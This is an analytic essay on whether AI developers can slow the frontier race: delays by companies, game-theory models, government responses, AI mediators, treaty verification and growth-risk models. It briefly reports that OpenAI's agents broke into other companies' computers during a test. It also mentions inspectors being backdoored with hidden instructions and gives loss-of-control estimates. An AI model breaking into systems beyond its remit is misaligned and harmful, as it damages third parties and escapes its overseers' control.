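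Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and planned to move more than a hundred others. However, the company continued small-scale research and development while it delayed pretraining its next model, according to *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026).

Anthropic also began testing a rule on using AI to build AI. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may use the model for safety work but not to make future models more capable. This gives safety researchers a two-week head start, which partly offsets an uneven speed-up. The rule has more effect in a faster race, because 14 days is 4% of the time between models that come a year apart but 23% if they come every two months.

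Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The typical leader stays on top of Epoch's index for not much longer than that delay. Tech Trenches gives the delay less weight, because Anthropic kept selling new products and released two models as recently as 9 November. Google also kept up its releases. Freedom Bunker counts four in the Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November.

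Outsiders can't easily check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic alone also decides when its safeguards are good enough. Still, there is some independent reason to believe the company, because it disclosed a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus in October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

Outside evaluators could provide a better check. But the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised. Without that access, a rival could still build up the kind of hidden lead described earlier.

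In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on a measure of how well models predict text and not pass a set score until they could monitor their models properly. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026) notes that he did not say what the first threshold would be and that rivals would have to trust one another's numbers. A company might also stay within the limit and still make its models more capable, because some reasoning techniques improve them without changing their score.

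### How governments responded

President Trump rejected a slowdown within days of Amodei's first essay. According to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, he said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". His argument is about how much the winner gains, not how fast the race is moving. If he is right that the winner takes everything, the United States has little reason to hold back unless it is confident that China will too.

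On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord, which courts cannot enforce, covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. These measures might reveal a dangerous practice sooner, but they don't limit how fast each company develops AI.

The United States had also announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. If an AI system accidentally attacked a foreign network, the channel could help the system's owners explain what had happened before the other side retaliated, but it would not limit either country's progress in AI.

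The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* explains that Amodei had ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought governments could most easily ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Shared testing before release would be harder, a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still, and a full pause hardest. He argued that slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast would give up little strategic advantage, and compared a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but preserved each side's deterrent. By December 2026, neither government had agreed to such a limit.

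### Does the record fit the models?

In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, no company slows down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic each did, so at least some of their decisions did not have that game's payoffs. The most likely reason is that continuing had itself become risky. If OpenAI had kept training agents that broke into other companies' computers, it would have risked further attacks whether or not its rivals paused.

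In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Connor Martin calls the situation a kind of prisoner's dilemma. But he says neither company wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage, which is closer to the coordination game. Altman's reported remarks to his staff also fit the coordination game, though an executive in a prisoner's dilemma could have made them too.

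The pacing model, in which companies race ahead of a rising safety threshold, fits the companies' behavior better. It predicts more restraint when companies see more danger, and most of the pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face. In the model, a leading company may also slow down while its rival races if the danger is great enough, as Anthropic did while Google released new models. Both companies also said they would resume once their safeguards had improved, much as companies in the model wait for safety work to catch up.

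However, the model fits the companies' behavior only loosely, because nobody can measure how much danger they perceived. If they had kept racing, one could have explained that too, by saying they thought the danger was low. The model also assumes that a disaster reduces the company's own profits, but executives may have been thinking of the public as well.

A few months of evidence from one industry cannot isolate the effect of speed. In the pacing model, faster progress in capabilities makes slowing down less attractive, while greater danger makes it more attractive. Both speed and danger changed in 2026, so a pause at one company shows at most that the effect of danger outweighed the effect of speed there for a time. Separating the two would require comparing similar companies that faced the same dangers at different speeds, but only a handful of companies are in this race. The promises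 that companies loosened in 2025 and early 2026 are also hard to attribute to speed, since companies were competing for more money as well as moving faster.

### Other reasons to call for a slowdown

Legal and commercial risk could explain much of what OpenAI did, because its own agents attacked Hugging Face. It explains Anthropic's delay less well, since Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Even so, Anthropic would suffer directly if someone stole its next model, so better security is in its interest whatever its rivals do.

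Some critics see these moves as marketing. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay. Its shares rose by about 7% when the delay made headlines, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. Martin argues that the stock market generally discourages such delays, and AI shares fell after the companies called for a slowdown in September. OpenAI postponed its own share offering because of safety concerns, which would be an odd choice if it was trying to promote the offering.

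A reputation for caution can still be valuable, and not only to investors. In a passage that thezvi quotes, Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. If customers and staff prefer careful companies, a company gains less by racing ahead alone. On this account, commercial motives help restraint spread, so a company's restraint can be real even if it has a commercial motive.

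Smaller companies worry instead that the leaders want to protect their position. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful companies from one country would get a waiver from competition law to agree on how fast the technology should advance. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, similarly complained that only large companies could afford the lawyers that the second essay's proposed rules would require. Amodei wants those rules to apply only to frontier companies, so a small firm would be exempt until it tried to catch up.

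AI companies that agree to slow down might be serving themselves at their customers' expense, like grocers who agree on prices. They might also be avoiding a disaster that would hurt everyone. An agreement that let outsiders see the safety work done in the extra time would be easier to tell from a cartel.

### A Cold War tactic?

Beijing called the proposals fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times described them as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and exclude China from AI governance. Amodei's own statements gave the charge some support. He wrote that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the United States and the world. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced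 chips and stop its companies from training on the outputs of American models.

A slowdown on those terms requires China to accept second place, which it has little reason to do unless it also fears the technology or expects the United States to share the benefits later.

In his objection, Trump assumes that the United States would lose its lead if it slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doubts this, because Chinese companies rely partly on following American ones. It estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of newer models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change or even widen. Limits on American computing power would reduce the lead more, but ChinaTalk does not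 expect them to eliminate it.

If that estimate is right, the United States would have room for more restraint than Trump suggests. Beijing would also have less reason to see longer release delays as a concession, because American companies could keep improving their systems in private while Chinese companies had less to copy.

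## Can AI speed up coordination as well as competition?

Society can stop competition from getting too far ahead by slowing the race or by speeding up safety work and lawmaking. Society may also keep up anyway, because organisations take years to put new technology to use, AI can help rivals negotiate and check agreements, and faster growth may get the world through dangerous periods sooner. But slow adoption doesn't slow the companies that build AI, and neither better tools nor more wealth will make rivals choose safety if they still gain by racing.

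### Does slow adoption leave time to adapt?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI, like earlier technologies, will spread through society only as fast as organisations can change. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, explains the three stages they distinguish: creating a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. A sudden advance in invention need not speed up diffusion.

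Their later summary, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, concludes that people can worry less about how fast AI capabilities develop. The benefits and risks arise when organisations deploy AI, which gives companies, regulators and users many chances to influence the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

Slides by Narayanan compare AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, once they rearranged their factories around machines with their own motors. The slides also report that about 40% of American adults were using generative AI in 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

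More recent figures also suggest steady growth rather than a sudden jump. In a regular US Census Bureau survey that asked the same question each time, about 18% of firms reported using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. Half of all firms would be using AI by early 2031 if the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, or in 2029 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. The survey counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it, so deep changes probably lag behind these figures.

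This gives people whose jobs or markets depend on ordinary firms some years to negotiate new rules. But we can learn little from the survey about the race among AI developers, who can use a new model in their own research as soon as they finish training it. Anthropic was already using Claude to write most of its new code when fewer than a quarter of US firms used AI at all.

AI can also do harm before any customer uses it, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent that can reach outside computers has in effect been deployed, wherever its developer runs it. But by that definition, deployment can begin inside the laboratory, and most of the people who are supposed to shape it won't know.

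*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. It also warns against letting defences fall behind while adversaries improve their attacks. Slow adoption could cause this, because a criminal can try a new model the day it is released, whereas a hospital has to check its contracts, test the software and train its staff before using the same model to protect its network.

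### Can AI delegates make better deals?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to make some agreements possible that people cannot reach today. Sometimes a party would have to reveal a secret to get a good deal, but revealing it would weaken the party's position if the talks failed. Because AI systems can forget, two AI delegates could share everything with each other, announce only the agreed deal and forget the rest.

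Suppose a company would pay up to $80 million for a business whose owner would accept $60 million. Both sides bluff. The buyer claims it can pay at most $65 million and the owner refuses anything below $75 million, so they miss a deal that would have created $20 million of gains. If their AI delegates compared the true figures and split the difference, the price would be $70 million.

An owner who knows that the delegates always choose the midpoint can still work out from the price that the buyer would have paid $80 million. The midpoint rule also gives each side a reason to lie to its own delegate. If the buyer reports a limit of $70 million and the owner reports the truth, the price falls to $65 million. If both exaggerate as much as they did in person, there is again no deal. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary procedure can secure every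 worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy when buyer and seller each know only their own value and either value might be higher.

AI delegates are more useful when they can check confidential information themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. A delegate could read a business's accounts, confirm that its profits are real and then forget its customer list. Two AI companies that had agreed to limit their training could let a delegate search both companies' records and report only whether the limit had been kept. Both companies would need proof that the delegate had forgotten everything else, since whoever runs the computer could have kept a copy.

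AI could also lower the cost of bargaining among many people. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a huge workforce of AI brokers that find and arrange mutually beneficial trades. Suppose a factory's night shift earns it $30,000 a year and costs each of 1,000 neighbours $50 in lost sleep. If each neighbour pays the factory $35 to stop, the factory gains $5,000 and each neighbour gains $15. But if reaching the agreement takes an hour of each neighbour's time, worth $20, the deal isn't worth making. AI delegates that could arrange it for $1 per neighbour would leave each neighbour $14 better off.

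But one neighbour can do better by refusing to pay, because the other 999 still offer enough. This is the free-rider problem from the first section, and an AI delegate that serves its owner well will free-ride on its owner's behalf. The delegates could sign a contract that takes effect only if at least 900 neighbours pay, but then everyone would like to be among the 100 who don't. If the contract requires all 1,000, any one of them can hold out for a better price. Even when AI makes an agreement easy to reach, each neighbour still has an incentive to stay out of it. The contracts that worked so well for language models in Tewolde and colleagues' games had built-in enforcement.

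### An AI mediator

In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Tessler and co-authors at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, on political disagreements. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question about British politics or society. A language model drafted several statements meant to capture what the group could agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the best predicted support, then revised it after members criticised it.

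The experiments involved 5,734 participants. In a direct comparison, they preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and they rated the machine's statements as clearer and less biased. Their opinions also moved closer together after the discussion. The result also held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members resembled the UK population.

A 56% preference is a modest lead, and the human mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Still, a machine that mediates about as well as a person could serve thousands of groups at once. It produces a statement that people endorse, which falls short of an agreement that they will keep even when it is against their interests. A joint statement might be enough for companies in a coordination game, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely endorse it and still race.

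The mediator also saved less time than one might expect, because people still had to write their opinions, read the drafts and criticise them. Skipping those steps would have been faster, but it would have given participants much less reason to regard the statement as their own.

### Checks that a rival will trust

An agreement to slow down needs a way to detect cheating. Gan describes a proposal in which the United States and China would pause AI development and verify each other's compliance. Each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies would train models only in audited facilities. Some rules on AI companies are much easier to check than others, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) lists what a regulator would have to observe to enforce a range of them.

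| Rule | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|
| Pause | That no computing power goes into training or improving models |
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research | That companies classify their computing honestly and publish their safety research |
| Delay before a new model can help with AI research | Which model the researchers are using |
| Cap on the monthly risk of catastrophe | How dangerous the company's AI is |

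AI could help most with the first three. It could compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work, read millions of log entries, or look for undeclared buildings in satellite images. Outsiders already do part of this. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the power capacity of the largest AI data centres from satellite images and permits. But power capacity doesn't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. No treaty yet limits AI development, so nobody has tried using AI to verify that rival states are complying with one.

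Automated checks will also produce false alarms. Suppose an AI inspector examines 10,000 computing jobs a month and wrongly flags one honest job in a thousand. Even if everyone complies, it will raise about ten false alarms a month. People from both sides then have to investigate them, and if that takes weeks, the inspector's speed does little to shorten the response time. If governments respond without investigating, the agreement might collapse over an error, as in the earlier example of companies that watched a noisy price.

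Each country would also have reason to distrust an inspector built by the other. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that insiders could plant hidden instructions in the AI systems that run an army. The same method could make an inspector ignore one kind of training run or copy secrets while it checks for violations. Each side could use its own inspector instead, but then each would be letting a rival's software search its most valuable computers. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector that reports only "yes" or "no" would reduce that threat if both sides trusted its code and the chips it ran on.

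Solving these problems could bring large benefits. In Gan's earlier example, halving the cost of monitoring extended the pause by about a year. But cheaper checks would help least with the fourth rule, because even if assessors can read an AI system's logs quickly, they have no agreed way to measure the chance that it will cause a catastrophe.

### Promises that bind the winner

AI might also help hold states to promises they will later want to break. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that two countries could build a treaty into their automated armies, so that neither army would obey an order to violate it. Or a third party could run "treaty bots" that enforced an agreement on both countries. A rising power could then commit itself to treating its rival well, and the rival would lose its reason to attack early.

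The best time for rivals to promise to share is before anyone knows who will win. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, a country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having all of them, so rivals could both gain by agreeing that the winner will share. Once one of them has won, it has nothing to gain from the deal, so a faster race leaves less time to make one.

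Strong commitments can also be dangerous. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that two states could bind themselves to an agreement forever, even if both came to regret it, or a state could commit irrevocably to retaliate for an attack, even if doing so would badly harm itself. A commitment to retaliate can deter an attack, but it also means that a false alarm could start a war that no one on either side could stop.

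### Can faster growth make the world safer?

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that speeding up technology in general usually improves humanity's chances of survival. One reason they give is that if a dangerous technology already exists, every year spent with it carries a risk, and faster progress shortens the time before something safer replaces it. Stopping progress would not protect us, because a constant yearly risk, however small, eventually leads to disaster.

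The effect of faster technological progress on the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how the danger arises. Suppose humanity must pass through a dangerous period that would last 50 years at the present speed of progress, with a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. The table shows the chance of catastrophe over the whole period at that speed and at twice that speed.

| Source of the danger | Present speed, 50 years | Double speed, 25 years |
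|---|---|---|
| Having the technology, so each year carries the same risk | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Taking each new step, at any speed | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Rushing, so doubling the speed quadruples the yearly risk | 9.5% | 18.1% |

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the first kind state risk and the second transition risk. In a revised version of their paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026), that the safest rate can be finite if rushed experiments are disproportionately dangerous, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk.

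Their argument also depends on wealth. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and their lives become more valuable to them, so they will give up more for safety. In the 2024 model, a planner chooses how much consumption to sacrifice to reduce the hazard. At first the planner accepts all the new dangers, because people are poor and the benefits are large. Later the planner spends more and more on safety, and the hazard falls. Economists call this rise and fall in the hazard a Kuznets curve. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

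In their illustrative simulation, the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year today and peaks around the middle of this century, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Jumping ten years ahead along the same path raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it skips ten risky years. If the jump added a 1.1% chance of catastrophe, for instance through badly controlled AI, that would cancel the gain.

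### What the growth argument assumes about policy

The optimistic result assumes that putting all the gains from growth into safety can lower the hazard, and that the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as consumption rises. In the simulation, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar by about 65%. If it cut that value by half or less, even a wise planner would keep accepting too much danger, and catastrophe would be certain in the end.

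Safety measures must also speed up along with dangerous technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give their own counterexample, in which dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures keep improving at a fixed pace. In the slow version, the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving forever. In the fast version, the hazard still falls every year, but too slowly, and the chance of survival drops to zero. Many people fear this kind of uneven speed-up from AI. 2PM's post goes further than the model by recommending speed as the general answer to danger.

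Most important for a race, the planner acts for everyone and has no rival, so the model leaves out the societal alignment problem. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of the first version, objected that states may keep spending on dangerous technology because they fear conquest, however rich their citizens become. A rich country might value safety highly and still race, for the same reason that companies in a prisoner's dilemma do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving more resources to every firm in a crowded race made AGI more dangerous.

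MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a partial answer to this objection. They suggest that AI could make the world so much richer that a small share of a peaceful future would be worth more than winning a destructive contest. Leaders who understood this would have more to lose by racing. But they would have to believe that the abundance was coming and that their rival would share it.

The argument that faster development shortens exposure to dangerous systems is still a fair challenge to people who want to slow AI down. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* addresses it by including both kinds of risk. Its scenario borrows judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the scenario, a company working at full speed needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of losing control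 of AI along the way. If safety research achieves nothing, moving computing power away from capability research for the whole period raises that chance by about 5 percentage points, because the company spends longer with dangerous systems.

A one-year pause at the start lowers it by about 5 points even then. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company then moves faster through the later, more dangerous stages. This estimate includes only the danger during the transition, and the effect would be weaker if the danger continued afterwards.

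When safety research works, doing it during a delay matters far more than the delay itself. Gan examines a plan in which a company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research and then develops AI at the original pace. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can keep supporting safety research. Even if that research is about 30% less productive than the scenario assumes, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

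All these numbers depend on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If it provides less than 57% of what the scenario assumes, no plan can satisfy both the scenario's cap on monthly risk and its one-year limit on delay. Extra time and extra wealth are valuable only if somebody can use them to improve safety.

### Why good tools may not make institutions fast

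MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the past century's discoveries squeezed into ten years, while people think no faster and elections come no more often. At that pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the talks, later wrote that the Americans would probably have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within a day.

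AI advisers could help governments think faster, if governments use them. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that purchasing rules and worries about confidential data may keep officials from using the best systems at critical moments, and that leaders may follow only the advice they already like. They recommend removing these obstacles early.

Some delays serve a purpose, however. After a drug company announced the results of its Covid vaccine trial in 2020, almost a month passed before US regulators held the main advisory meeting. The regulator must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead, which gives outsiders time to read the evidence and prepare objections. This makes the decision easier to trust. Even if AI summarised the trial in minutes, it could not consent to the decision on the public's behalf.

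Suppose a law takes 24 months: 12 for research and drafting, and 12 for consultation, debate and votes. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the law still takes more than 13 months. AI may also lengthen the second half. If companies and campaigners can write objections with AI as easily as job applicants now write cover letters, officials will have more to read and will find it harder to tell which objections reflect real concern.

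The European Union's experience in 2026 shows how much the type of rule matters. Its AI Act became law in 2024, more than three years after the European Commission proposed it. Strict duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were not ready in time. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a postponement, which took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. Many of the duties will now begin in December 2027, 16 months late, and those for AI built into regulated products will begin in August 2028. At the recent pace, the lead in AI will change hands about ten times during those 16 months.

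From 2 December 2026, the same law bans AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. This ban was not in the Commission's proposal. Lawmakers added it during the negotiations, so it became law in less than eight months. Almost everyone could recognise the harm, and the ban did not need a long technical standard to define a safe version.

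This contrast suggests that legislatures can act quickly against a narrow, visible abuse. A race to build powerful AI is harder to regulate, because experts disagree about the danger, the rules need technical detail and the companies affected have a lot to lose. An early disaster might produce agreement, but waiting for one is a poor plan if it could be irreversible.

Lawmakers can save time by approving a response in advance. For example, during most of the trading day, US stock exchanges automatically halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls by 7%. Regulators and exchanges took time to debate the rule, but computers can now apply it immediately. A similar rule for AI could require a company to suspend a model that had broken into outside systems, and leave questions of blame and repair until afterwards. It would work only for dangers that people had foreseen and could measure,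 and a company in another country could keep running such a model unless its own government had adopted the same rule.
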